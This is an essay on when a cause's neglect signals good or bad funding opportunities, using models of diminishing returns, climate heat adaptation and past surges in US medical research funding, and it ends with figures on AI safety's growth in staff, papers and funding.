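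Other data suggest that the number of papers grows almost in proportion to the number of researchers. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) found that papers per author rose only very weakly as the number of authors grew in physics, mathematics and economics. *The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions* (2020) found that the typical institution's output of papers grew roughly in proportion to its number of researchers. Both results are weak evidence about value, because a field can keep producing papers at the same rate while its discoveries become less important. Wagner-Döbler counted leading contributors instead and found that returns were already diminishing in the early phases of 19th-century sciences.

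Evidence that returns rise across a whole young field is weak. The case is stronger for particular projects with an identifiable obstacle, such as a missing vote, an unfinished vaccine or a team with no experienced staff.

### Why charities can stay too small

Economists have a reason to expect diminishing returns in competitive markets. Suppose a bakery can sell as much bread as it likes at the market price, and each extra loaf costs less to make than the one before. If baking one more loaf is worthwhile, baking the next is even more so. The bakery therefore keeps growing, using profits or borrowed money, until each extra loaf starts to cost more than the last. A bakery that stays small has higher costs per loaf and may lose its customers to larger rivals. Most surviving firms should therefore have grown past the stage of rising returns.

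Charities don't face the same pressure as businesses to reach an efficient size. The people they help usually don't pay, so a charity that becomes more effective doesn't automatically earn more money to expand. It can't easily borrow against the good it will do later, so it has to persuade donors, who may look only at its present results or wait for someone else to give first. A charity can also survive at an inefficient size as long as a few supporters like it.

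A large foundation can overcome this by paying the whole set-up cost. Smaller donors need to know whether others will join them. If each extra dollar given to a charity still does more good than the last, news that another donor has just given it $1 million is a reason to give more, though someone relying on neglectedness would take it as a reason to give elsewhere.

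## When is neglect a sign that a cause is not worth funding?

A cause's small budget doesn't by itself show whether other funders overlooked the cause or considered it and decided that their money would do more good elsewhere.

Suppose every other funder shares a donor's values, is at least as well informed and wants to do as much good as possible. Whenever the next dollar would do more good against malaria than against tuberculosis, these funders move money from tuberculosis to malaria. As malaria's budget grows and tuberculosis's shrinks, the next dollar does less good against malaria and more against tuberculosis, until the two are equal. The next dollar then does the same good in every funded cause, so a donor learns nothing by comparing their budgets. Causes with no funding are worse, because these funders would already have funded any whose first dollar did more good than the next dollar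 elsewhere.

This argument doesn't dispute diminishing returns. It relies on them, since moving money evens out marginal values only if they fall as budgets grow.

Few groups of funders are this well informed or this united. Donors choosing among GiveWell's top charities come fairly close, because GiveWell directs its own money where it expects the next grant to do the most good. For most causes, other funders share some of the donor's values and know some things the donor doesn't.

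### The part a donor can't see

A simple model shows how much this matters:

good done = (p + u) × ln(r)

Here r is the cause's funding from other people and p is its importance and tractability as the donor perceives them. The donor's error is u, the part of importance and tractability that they can't see. It is positive for causes they underrate and negative for causes they overrate, and it averages zero if their scores are unbiased. Returns are logarithmic, so:

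marginal value = (p + u) / r

The donor knows only p and r, so the best estimate is p plus the average u of causes with that score and that budget, all divided by r. If other funders choose without regard to u, the average is zero and the estimate is p/r. A cause with half the budget then looks twice as good, as the usual argument for neglected causes implies.

If other funders can see some of u, they give more to causes where it is positive. Causes with small budgets then tend to have negative u, so p + u is lower in neglected causes, which offsets some of the benefit of a small r. If funders completely equalize marginal values across causes, p + u is proportional to r and the benefit disappears.

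Comparing only causes that score equally on importance and tractability doesn't solve the problem, because the scores measure p. If two causes look equally good but one gets three times as much money, the gap may be evidence that they aren't equally good.

For example, suppose a donor gives a large group of causes the same score, p = 10. In half of them u is −5 and in the other half it is +5, so their true quality is 5 or 15. Other funders give $5 million to half the causes and $15 million to the other half. The table shows what happens as they get better at giving the larger budgets to the better causes.

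| Share of causes with the budget that suits their quality | Expected value of the next dollar in a $5 million cause (arbitrary units) | Expected value of the next dollar in a $15 million cause | Advantage of the less-funded cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 2.0 | 0.67 | 3 times |
| 60% | 1.8 | 0.73 | 2.5 times |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.93 | 1.3 times |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |

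A donor who ignored u would expect a threefold advantage in every row. But the advantage is less than twofold even if other funders are right only three-quarters of the time.

Neglect can even be a bad sign among funded causes. Suppose u is −8 or +8 instead, so true quality is 2 or 18. Suppose also that other funders identify every good cause but give each only $15 million, compared with $5 million for each bad one. The next dollar is then worth 1.2 in the crowded causes and 0.4 in the neglected ones. When funders recognise quality but move too little money towards it, the best opportunities are in the causes that already have the most funding.

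### Neglect for reasons unrelated to quality

A donor can avoid this problem by looking for causes whose budgets are small for reasons unrelated to u. The most promising reason is that other funders have different values. Suppose that, in the example above, a $5 million cause helps animals and a $15 million cause helps people. Both have a true quality of 10 by the donor's values, but other funders give animals a third of the weight the donor does. The animal cause's small budget is then no evidence of a hidden flaw, and the cause regains its full threefold advantage.

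80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a research note by Paul Christiano, derives the rule that caring K times more than society about some outcome makes work on it about K times as effective, other things equal. To apply the rule, a donor has to estimate how much society cares, and Christiano suggests doing this by looking at trades people actually make. For example, if a disaster would cause $1 billion of property damage and kill a thousand people, society's concern about it should roughly match what people pay to avoid similar damage and deaths in other settings.

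Donors should consider how far their values differ from those of the least committed person who still funds the cause, rather than from the average citizen's. Someone who values hens ten times as much as the public does may find that the existing funders of hen campaigns value hens as much and have already paid for the best work.

The rule also applies only to opportunities that society thinks are almost worth funding. Christiano warns that an option society doesn't consider at all could be "arbitrarily bad". So a small budget is more reassuring than none, because it means somebody found something worth paying for.

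Policies that help one group at another's expense add a different complication. Suppose a law would improve hens' lives but make eggs more expensive, and by ordinary values the two effects nearly cancel out. Nobody pushes for the law or objects to it much, so the rule seems to imply an almost infinite return for a donor who cares a lot about hens. Christiano thinks the real return is at least as good as in the simple case but perhaps not dramatically better, because other people with similar values are probably already campaigning for the law.

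*Everything is neglected*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a simpler way to look for differences in values, which is to ask which group lies at the edge of the donor's moral concern. A donor who cares about people at home and abroad will usually find those abroad more neglected, and one who also cares about animals will find the unpopular ones more neglected still. Of about 50 charities started by AIM, a charity incubator, the post identifies the one for shrimp as right on that edge.

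The shrimp example also shows where the method can go wrong. A commenter pointed out that people may leave shrimp out because they doubt that shrimp can suffer, not because they would disregard the suffering if it were real. Such doubts are about facts, and other funders might be right. They therefore belong in the model's u, and a donor who treats them as a difference in values will overrate the cause.

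Future people are neglected partly because many funders give them little weight, and partly because people find it hard to think about small or uncertain risks, even to themselves. Neglect caused by poor reasoning tends to be less stable than neglect caused by indifference. As climate change became more visible, people had selfish reasons to spend money on it, whereas caged hens will never be able to reward anyone for helping them. If a cause is neglected because of poor reasoning, a donor might do most good by drawing attention to it early and leaving much of the later work to others.

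Neglect is more suspicious when solving the problem would make someone rich, powerful or famous. A company that learned to forecast much better than its rivals would profit from it, and a scholar who found a reliable way to prevent wars would have a brilliant career. If few people work on such problems, the most likely explanation may be that nobody knows how to make progress. Similarly, it would be surprising if researchers had missed a simple cure for a common cancer, but much less so for a rare disease with too few patients to attract them.

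Even then, the cause may be neglected for reasons other than intractability. Scientists can spend their careers failing to achieve nuclear fusion and still be respected, but failing at a problem that colleagues consider eccentric is embarrassing. Some good problems may therefore stay neglected just because few people already work on them. People who don't mind looking foolish have an advantage on these problems, though they can easily overestimate how little they mind.

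### Have other funders looked?

Defenders of the neglectedness heuristic doubt that other funders are as well informed as the selection argument requires. A low share price reflects the opinions of many analysts who would have made money by spotting a bargain. Philanthropy has no comparable group of analysts, so a charity's small budget may mean only that hardly anyone has examined it. A donor who has studied an obscure cause for several months may know more about it than any other potential donor.

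This reply is persuasive for new and obscure causes, but much less so for climate change, global poverty or nuclear security, which many capable people have already studied. A donor can sometimes find out whether a cause was considered and set aside or just overlooked. GiveWell, for instance, publishes the programmes it considered and set aside as well as those it recommends. Neglect is stronger evidence against a cause that was set aside for stated reasons than against one that nobody has written about.

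Defenders also argue that donors learn more from neglected causes. A funder might learn a lot from a first serious study of how to feed people after a global famine, but little from one more literature review on a familiar topic. But information is more valuable when it can affect how more money is spent. A study that overturned the case for mass deworming, a well-funded health programme, could redirect far more money than a study of something nobody funds. Funders who test many new ideas once and back those with the best first results are also likely to fund some flukes.

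Other replies cite evidence that returns diminish in research, politics and movement building. Even conclusive evidence of this wouldn't answer the selection argument, which already assumes diminishing returns. The evidence is relevant to the separate worry that returns might rise, but its quality is mixed.

In research, whether returns diminish depends partly on whether progress is measured in percentage or absolute gains. In politics, defenders of diminishing returns cite studies of lobbying and campaign spending. Critics respond that the lobbying studies show that lobbying works better on issues the public ignores, which doesn't establish that the second dollar spent on an issue achieves less than the first. The campaign studies also address a different question, since they found no effect of advertising in general elections and some effect in primaries and local races.

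New members of a movement do further work and recruit others, so early growth compounds. Critics reply that returns could still either rise or fall as the movement grows. Returns to recruitment would rise only if new members became easier to persuade as the movement grew, perhaps because more people had heard of it.

No very cheap way of doing good can have constant returns at every level of spending. At $100 per life saved, for example, $1 trillion would save 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive. But this doesn't show that a cause with $5 million in funding has better opportunities left than one with $15 million.

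Defenders say that experience supports the heuristic, at least where results have come in. They add that people who use it also ask why a cause is neglected. If so, their successes support checking the reasons for neglect rather than relying on small budgets. A fair test of the heuristic would have to count failures as well as successes, and compare the full record with what similar donors achieved in crowded causes.

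Such a comparison might be hard to set up. Some effective altruists worked on polling and message-testing in US politics. One critic of the heuristic says they outcompeted established groups by finding valuable work that nobody was doing. Although politics is a crowded cause, that kind of work within it may have been neglected.

### One cause, two budgets

A donor who knows why a cause is neglected still has to measure how neglected it is. Oesterheld thinks it is difficult to infer the value of adding dollars or workers from the number already there, because returns can diminish on different scales and along curves of different shapes.

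How much money a cause appears to receive also depends on where people draw its boundary. Karthik's 2022 *cause area climate adaptation in low income countries* assessed efforts to reduce the harm done by a given amount of warming, including cooling for people exposed to extreme heat. It called the area very neglected, with "almost no organizations". None of the seven climate charities recommended by Vox's Future Perfect worked mainly on adaptation, nor did any of the three recommended by The Life You Can Save.

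A reader then pointed out that, according to the OECD, about 21% of the roughly $79 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries, or nearly $17 billion, goes to adaptation. Karthik agreed that leaving this out was an oversight, and found that half of the adaptation money went to water and sanitation, farming, forestry and fishing. A civil servant from a developing country replied that the estimates meant "almost nothing", because the money was badly invested and tiny compared with the need.

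The field looks almost empty if we count only specialist charities, and thousands of times larger if we include official finance. Neither figure is wrong, but a scorer has to use the same boundary throughout. Suppose a $1 million grant for fans in poor urban districts would save 2,000 years of healthy life. The table describes that grant as part of a narrow cause and as part of a broad one. Apart from the $17 billion figure, the numbers are invented.

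| | Fans for poor urban districts | Climate adaptation in developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years at stake | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Existing spending | $5 million | $17 billion |
| Increase in resources from the grant | 20% | 0.006% |
| Share of the problem the grant solves | 2% | 0.002% |
| Healthy years saved | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The broad cause is more important and less neglected, and the two differences cancel once the scorer estimates tractability properly. A careless scorer might take the stakes from the second column and everything else from the first. The grant would then appear to save 2 million healthy years, a thousand times the true figure. People can easily make this mistake with a cause like "improving institutional decision-making" if they credit it with all the benefits of wiser governments but count only the few people who describe their work in those terms.

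A donor who counts consistently still has to choose a boundary. Donors count existing resources to estimate how many good opportunities other people have already taken, so the count should include spending that competes for the opportunities the donor might fund. An air conditioner makes a heatwave warning less valuable to the people in that home, while a new sewer barely changes the warning's value. By this test, a count for heat should exclude much of the $17 billion and include a lot of private spending. Karthik cites a projection that India will add 1.1 billion air-conditioning units by 2050 and China 0.9 billion.

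Whether a cause looks neglected also depends on what it is compared with. As *everything is neglected* points out, almost every cause gets less money than some other cause, and clean energy gets less than university education but more than farmed animals. The post suggests comparing only the options a donor is choosing between, and describing them specifically. A donor deciding between clean energy and food systems would benefit from knowing which gets less climate funding, however much education gets.

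### Extreme heat and the search for someone to fund

Heat adaptation scores well on importance and neglectedness. Karthik cites an estimate that extreme heat killed 65,000 people in nine countries in 2019, up from 41,000 in 1990. Karthik also estimates, by comparing scenarios used in climate research, that a high level of adaptation would cut the total damage from climate change by 44–73%.

The reason for the neglect also looks encouraging. A town that adapts keeps the benefits, so it doesn't have to wait for other countries to act, as it would when cutting emissions. But the people at greatest risk are often too poor to pay for cooling. In one study of subsidised electricity connections, none of the newly connected households bought an air conditioner. Poverty explains why markets don't serve these people, and it isn't evidence that helping them is difficult.

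Even so, Karthik concluded that extra donations would almost certainly do less good than giving to GiveWell's top charities, because too few organisations could use the money. The area needed people to start more of them. Its neglect could therefore be a bad sign for a donor who wanted to support existing organisations, but a good sign for a founder or for a funder willing to pay the set-up costs.

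*Cause Exploration*, a post from the same year about extreme heat in South Asia, was more hopeful. It also called the area relatively neglected, but argued that a funder could contribute to practical solutions such as air conditioning and infrastructure changes. Donors who look for things to buy may find opportunities they would miss if they looked for specialist charities.

Later evidence suggests that the field was less empty than it appeared. In August 2025 ClimateWorks, a climate foundation, invited proposals for protecting city dwellers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from extreme heat. Brown, Hitt and Gasteiger (2026) report in *Building resilience to extreme heat* that ClimateWorks received 1,827 letters of interest in six weeks, asking for nearly $2 billion in total. Local organisations sent 65% of the letters, and 63% of applicants were new to ClimateWorks.

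Lists of recommended charities would miss many groups like these. Karthik admitted he had overlooked MEER, a non-profit that installs solar reflectors in low-income countries. The Self Employed Women's Association, an Indian union representing more than 3 million informal workers, isn't a climate charity. But it developed insurance that automatically pays low-income workers when the temperature passes a set threshold, which researchers are now testing in a randomised trial, according to J-PAL's *Insuring Against Extreme Heat*.

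Brown and colleagues conclude that the field is ready and lacks only funding, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. A letter of interest takes little effort to write, and ClimateWorks deliberately kept this first step simple. Only 78 organisations, about 4%, went on to submit full proposals. Cuts in foreign aid had left many groups looking for new donors, and some may have adapted existing projects to fit the call. ClimateWorks also has an interest in this conclusion because it is urging others to fund the work.

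Still, the average request was about $1.1 million. If each of the 78 organisations asked for that much, the total was roughly $85 million, far more than a donor would have expected to place in a field with almost no organisations. It is unclear from the call how many of those groups existed in 2022, or how much good their projects would do per dollar.

Nobody can yet measure the neglect of heat adaptation in dollars, either. Gow, of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, writes that adaptation gets only about 5% of all climate finance and that no one has worked out how much goes to heat. That 5% is a share of climate finance worldwide, while the OECD's 21% covers only finance for developing countries, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A donor interested in heat would learn more from reading the 78 proposals than from trying to work out the total.

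## What did past surges of money into one scientific problem buy?

Small causes sometimes become large ones within a few years. On several occasions, the United States has multiplied its spending on one disease or on medical research as a whole. The results give a rough check on how much good a sudden increase does. Most of the money went through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, which has separate institutes for cancer and many other diseases.

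| Surge | Yearly budget before | Yearly budget after | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute | $233 million (1971) | $815 million (1977) | 23% a year |
| HIV research at the NIH | $44 million (1984) | $740 million (1990) | 60% a year |
| The whole NIH | $13.7 billion (1998) | $27 billion (2003) | 15% a year |
| Alzheimer's and related dementias at the NIH | $630 million (2015) | $3.8 billion (2024) | 22% a year |
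| Operation Warp Speed (COVID vaccines) | Nothing (2019) | Roughly $18 billion (2020) | From nothing within a year |

These figures ignore inflation, which was high in the 1970s. In real terms, the cancer institute's budget grew about 2.3-fold, not 3.5-fold.

Congress increased funding for a disease when it was frightening or when scientists seemed close to an answer, rather than picking half of a set of similar diseases at random. These surges therefore weren't experiments, and some progress would probably have come without them.

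### Penicillin and the COVID vaccines

Sampat's *Taking Stock*, a review of the history and economics of NIH funding, describes the Second World War research effort as the first serious US government funding of medical research. The Committee on Medical Research set priorities with the military and paid for whatever it took to solve a problem quickly, including clinical trials and manufacturing. The results included mass-produced penicillin, blood substitutes and malaria treatments.

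Much of the science came before the wartime money. Alexander Fleming had noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1928, and a team in Oxford had tried it on patients by 1941, but nobody could make enough of it. The wartime money paid for the last stage of a long project. Dividing that money by the lives penicillin saved would credit the money with all the earlier work too.

Operation Warp Speed had a similar head start, because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and mRNA vaccines for decades. The programme backed six vaccine candidates using three technologies, and paid for production before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. US regulators authorised two of the six in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The regulators later authorised two more, but never authorised the other two.

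Backing several vaccine candidates at once has steeply diminishing returns. If each has an independent one-in-three chance of success, the first adds 33 percentage points to the chance of getting a vaccine and the sixth adds only about 4. The sixth could still be worth its cost, because trying the candidates one after another would have taken years while thousands of people died every day.

The Covid-19 vaccines arrived too soon after the money for slow background trends to explain them. But Operation Warp Speed was only partly responsible. Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccine was the first authorised in the US, accepted a US order for nearly $2 billion worth of doses but no US money for development, and they would probably have produced a vaccine without the programme. Warp Speed most clearly helped by speeding up other vaccines and making more doses available sooner.

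### Cancer and HIV

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Mary Lasker and other campaigners had wanted a more radical change. According to Sampat, they tried to take the cancer institute out of the NIH because they were so frustrated by its peer review, in which scientists judge each other's proposals. They wanted research to go beyond basic science and target specific problems.

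Doctors soon had some striking successes. By the end of the 1970s, the drug cisplatin had made advanced testicular cancer, once usually fatal, usually curable, although researchers had discovered the drug's effect on tumours before the surge began. The overall US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because people smoke less. Nobody can say with much confidence how much the funding of the 1970s contributed to this fall.

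Some of the cancer research helped against a different disease, AIDS. The cancer institute had paid for a long search for viruses that cause human cancer. The search found few, but it trained scientists to grow and detect retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Partly thanks to this work, French and American researchers identified HIV within three years of the first reports of AIDS in 1981. The first HIV drug, AZT, was a failed cancer drug from the 1960s. It worked against the virus in laboratory tests in 1985, and regulators approved it in 1987.

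Much better combinations of HIV drugs came into use in 1996, and the US death rate from HIV fell by nearly half in one year. A fall that sudden is much easier to credit to a treatment than a slow decline like the one in cancer deaths. It is harder to divide the credit between the NIH, which funded much of the research on the virus and many of the trials, and the companies that developed the drugs.

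The NIH also spent heavily on finding an HIV vaccine, but regulators licensed none in the next 25 years. Research on another approach to the same virus succeeded, often with money from the same institute.

### Alzheimer's disease

The Alzheimer's surge is the hardest to judge, because research it paid for may take another decade to reach patients. US regulators approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. In trials, these drugs slowed patients' decline by roughly a quarter to a third over 18 months. But companies were developing both before most of the new money arrived.

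The new money may also have changed scientists' proposals more than their results. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of health projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the resulting papers. Large funding programmes clearly reshaped the mix of projects but had a more moderate effect on the published research. Applicants might have relabelled existing work or found it difficult to do what they had promised.

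If returns are logarithmic, a sixfold budget shouldn't bring six times the progress, even if everything goes well. Suppose a field has spent $500 million a year for 20 years ($10 billion in total) and then gets $3 billion a year for nine years. Its total spending rises 3.7-fold, compared with 1.45-fold if the budget had stayed the same. Under the logarithmic model, the field makes about 3.5 times as much progress in those nine years as it would have without the surge.

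### How doubling the NIH's budget made grants scarce

Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then almost stopped increasing it. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, finds no sign of "a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research". It argues that the doubling made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

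Part of the trouble came from how long grants last. A typical NIH grant pays for about four years of research, so the agency has already promised most of each year's budget before the year starts. While its budget is growing, it can add new grants as well as replace the ones that end, but once growth stops it can only replace them.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 four-year grants running, and 250 of them end each year. It then increases the number running by 200 a year for five years, to 2,000. It makes 450 awards in each of the first four years. In the fifth year it makes 650, because it replaces the 450 grants awarded in the first year and adds another 200. In the sixth year the budget stays level, so the agency can only replace the 450 grants that end. If 2,000 scientists apply each year, the success rate falls from about 33% to 23% without any budget cut.

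Meanwhile, the boom creates more applicants. Universities put up new buildings and hire researchers whose salaries depend on winning grants. Their laboratories train graduate students and postdocs (researchers with a doctorate but no permanent job), and some of them soon apply for grants of their own. If the number of applicants in the example rises to 2,500, the success rate falls to 18%. If inflation raises research costs by 3.5% a year, a flat budget also loses about 13% of its value in four years.

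The NIH funded about 30% of applications for research projects in 2003 and only about 20% in 2006. Scientists who had trained during the funding boom were looking for their first grants just as the competition got tougher.

A slower increase would have made the drop in awards smaller. If the agency in the example had added 100 grants a year for ten years, it would have reached the same size, but awards would have fallen from 550 to 450 at the end instead of from 650 to 450.

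### Does the money buy research or higher pay?

A surge of money buys less additional research if it mainly raises scientists' pay. Goolsbee (1998) points out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes on salaries and that the supply of scientists responds little to higher pay. Using US survey data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

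Suppose a research budget goes entirely to salaries. If the government increases it by 50% and pay rises by 20% as a result, the budget buys only 25% more research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30–50% too high. Even private companies that get no public money have to pay their scientists more, so they may do less research.

Later research is more encouraging. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes a study of defence research in OECD countries by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research, and companies seem to have employed more people, not just paid them more. The study looked at the effect of earlier government funding, so companies may have had time to hire. If funding grows faster than universities can train people, more of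 it is likely to go to higher pay.

*The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) found that when an NIH-funded lab got an extra $100,000, about three-quarters of its additional direct spending went on employees. The money paid for more working time, especially from research staff and faculty. But one lab can hire people from another without affecting pay across the country. When all labs get more money at once, they have to attract people from other careers, train new people or pay their existing staff more.

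### The cost of changing a scientist's topic

A funder can also persuade established scientists to move to a neglected problem, but this is expensive. The economist Kyle Myers studied NIH competitions that each set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He looked at which scientists entered and how far each topic was from their previous work, and estimated how much money would make switching topics worthwhile for them.

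Myers estimated in a working paper that even a qualitatively small change in a scientist's direction would cost an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In a later summary for a general audience, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), he estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change 30% of their research. At that price, a $100 million fund could redirect 30% of the research of only 25 scientists.

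Myers also compared scientists who had submitted equally good proposals but had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers and wrote papers closer to the target topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. A short surge may therefore draw scientists from other fields only temporarily.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), the published version of the study, is more positive about targeted grants. It suggests that the scientists who pursue them may be productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost. According to Sampat, however, targeted grants no longer look more productive once Myers adjusts for differences between scientists and fields. The advantage seems to come from who applies, so it may not last if a funder runs many more competitions and has to fund weaker applicants.

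Researchers cost less to move to a new problem if they already work on a similar one. Some of the scientists who turned to HIV in the 1980s already studied retroviruses. Without such researchers to draw on, a funder would have had to pay people to give up years of specialised training. Students have less to give up, but training them takes years.

### What does one more grant produce?

People worried about diminishing returns at the NIH almost from the start. Its budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $81 million in 1955 and $959 million in 1965. Sampat describes a 1955 government review of whether the NIH had already outgrown the supply of worthwhile research. In 1963 Vannevar Bush, who had directed the wartime research effort, warned Congress that spending enough money would "inevitably support the trivial and mediocre". Most later official reviewers thought the money was well worth spending,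 but they relied on impressions and simple trends.

Economists have since found better comparisons. Reviewers score applications to the NIH, and its institutes generally fund the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off may be almost equally good, so comparing their outcomes helps separate the effect of the money from the quality of the scientists.

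Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied applications for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that scientists who miss out often find other funding. If so, the comparison measures how much a grant helps the winner, but not how much research would be lost if nobody provided the money.

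Results from other countries are similar. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on the productivity of young Russian medical researchers. Combining the Russian data with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, but the paper attributes it to the maturing of young scientists who were already productive, not to the grants.

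Sattari and colleagues found a much larger effect when they counted papers by everyone paid from a lab's grants, including trainees and staff. They compared each lab's output over time as its funding changed.

| What researchers counted | Extra papers per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Grant applicants' papers, winners compared with losers (Jacob and Lefgren) | 0.6 |
| Papers that acknowledge the lab's grants (Sattari and colleagues) | 1.2 |
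| All papers by people the lab's grants paid (Sattari and colleagues) | 8 |

The highest figure includes work that trainees do separately from the grant, perhaps after leaving the lab, though the grant may have made that work possible. The figure could also be too high if the NIH gives more money to labs that are about to become more productive anyway. The average citation impact of a lab's papers barely changed as its funding increased, so there is no obvious sign that the extra papers were worse.

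In the same data, the average number of papers per dollar is a misleading guide to what extra money buys. The typical lab had about $362,000 a year, and people connected with it published about 27 papers, or 7.5 for every $100,000. But an additional $100,000 led to only 0.8 more papers. The average is about nine times the marginal figure, partly because many of the 27 papers also had support from elsewhere.

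### From papers to drugs

Patents are closer to medicines than papers are. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used the cut-off to study whole research areas, such as cell signalling in cancer. An area that happens to have unusually many applications just above the line gets extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise. An extra $10 million from the NIH led to 2.7 more patents by private companies in related areas, or roughly one patent for every two to three grants. The count includes all related private patents, so it already accounts for any research that companies dropped because the government was funding similar work.

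Half the additional patents were for diseases the money wasn't meant for, as with AZT. Judging cancer research only by its effect on cancer would miss much of what it achieved, but a donor who wants to solve one particular problem will get less from basic research than the total number of patents suggests.

The windfalls are good evidence about grants near the cut-off, but a surge has to fund applications much further down the list. Researchers looked at grants further from the cut-off after the US administration proposed shrinking the NIH's budget, which prompted their work. The proposal would have cut the budget from about $48 billion in 2025 to $27 billion in 2026, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). Clancy writes in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that he and three colleagues used 27 years of review scores to identify the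 grants that a 40% smaller budget would have eliminated between 1980 and 2007.

MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that 59.4% of 557 drugs approved since 2000 had a patent citing at least one NIH-funded paper, and 51.4% had a patent citing at least one paper from a lower-scoring grant that would have been lost. The closeness of these figures is weak evidence that the lower-scoring grants were almost as valuable as the rest, because a drug's patents can cite several papers. If they cite five NIH-funded papers, and each has a 40% chance of coming from a lower-scoring grant, there is a 92% chance that at least one does.

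Only 65 drugs, or 11.7%, met a stricter test that required at least a quarter of the cited research to come from those grants. The researchers also acknowledge that a citation doesn't mean a drug depended on the paper. Their results suggest that grants well below the top of the list contribute to new drugs, but don't show how much less each one contributes.

It is also unclear whether funders should spread extra money widely. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* quotes a study by the biologist Wayne Wahls, in which less prestigious institutions produced 65% more papers per dollar of NIH funding than prestigious ones. This doesn't show that moving money would increase output, because prestigious institutions may do more expensive kinds of research. Sampat cites a 2025 working paper by Chandra and Xu with strong evidence that working at some institutions makes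 scientists more productive. If efficiency were all that mattered, this would be a reason to concentrate money at those institutions.

### What the better surges had in common

Penicillin, the COVID vaccines and the HIV drugs are the clearest successes. In each case, scientists already had much of the knowledge they needed and could soon tell whether a drug or vaccine worked. An HIV vaccine was an equally specific goal, but people who catch the virus almost never eliminate it naturally, so nobody knew what immune response a vaccine should produce. "Cure cancer" was a much vaguer goal, since cancer is many diseases with different causes.

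Trying several approaches at once also helped, particularly when delay was harmful. But a funder who needs quick results may miss discoveries that nobody was looking for. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the NIH's first grants programme, wrote in 1946 that wartime researchers often had to pass over promising side questions, which in normal times tend to lead to more important findings than the main line of research.

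Steady funding matters most when a surge trains people and sets up laboratories. The NIH's budget for HIV research kept growing after 1990, reaching about $2 billion in 2000, so the people who had joined the field could stay. Warp Speed, by contrast, bought a product, vaccines that would have kept working even if the programme had closed soon afterwards.

Even a short gap in funding can break up a research team. Tham (2020) studied labs whose NIH grants lapsed while they waited for renewal. In the two years around the delay, these labs cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mostly by reducing their total payroll. Labs with other grants could limit the effect. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, a later study by Tham and three colleagues, examines what happened to lab staff, many of them graduate students or postdocs, when renewals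 were at least 30 days late. Good Science Project discusses this study in *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*.

These surges can't show by themselves how fast returns diminish. The NIH doubling had the largest starting budget and one of the least visible results, as diminishing returns would predict, but it had no single target and its funding levelled off abruptly. HIV research started with much less money and achieved more, but it had a newly discovered virus to target and companies eager to sell drugs.

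People also tend to remember surges because of how they turned out. Suppose a government launches 20 large programmes and four succeed. If people still talk about those four and one spectacular failure, surges seem to work 80% of the time instead of 20%. The NIH's artificial heart programme began in 1964 with hopes of implanting a heart by about 1970. Surgeons didn't implant the first permanent one until 1982, and the patient lived for 112 days. Sampat lists this programme and the War on Cancer among the large targeted efforts that researchers have hardly evaluated.

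A fairer sample would include every large budget change, whatever its results. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) comes closest, using all significant postwar changes in research funding at five major US agencies. It found that increases in non-defence funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher productivity, with implied returns of 140–210%. This is good evidence that public research money has paid off on average, but an average across agencies and decades doesn't show whether a sudden surge into one small field will do as well.

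## How much have AI safety's staff, papers and funding grown?

AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many donors chose it partly because few people worked on it. It has since attracted far more people and money, though the size of the increase depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at AI safety organisations | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 26% |
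| All staff at AI safety organisations | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 40% |
| The same, with 2022 recalculated from the 2025 list | 700 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 16% |
| Safety papers at three machine-learning conferences | 48 (2022) | 744 (2025) | 149% |
| Safety's share of all papers at those conferences | 0.96% (2022) | 6.07% (2025) | 85% |
| AI safety commitments by the largest funder | $168 million (2024) | $351 million (2025) | 109% |
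| Giving by 11 philanthropic funders | $0.55 billion (2025) | $1.8 billion (2026, expected) | about 220% |
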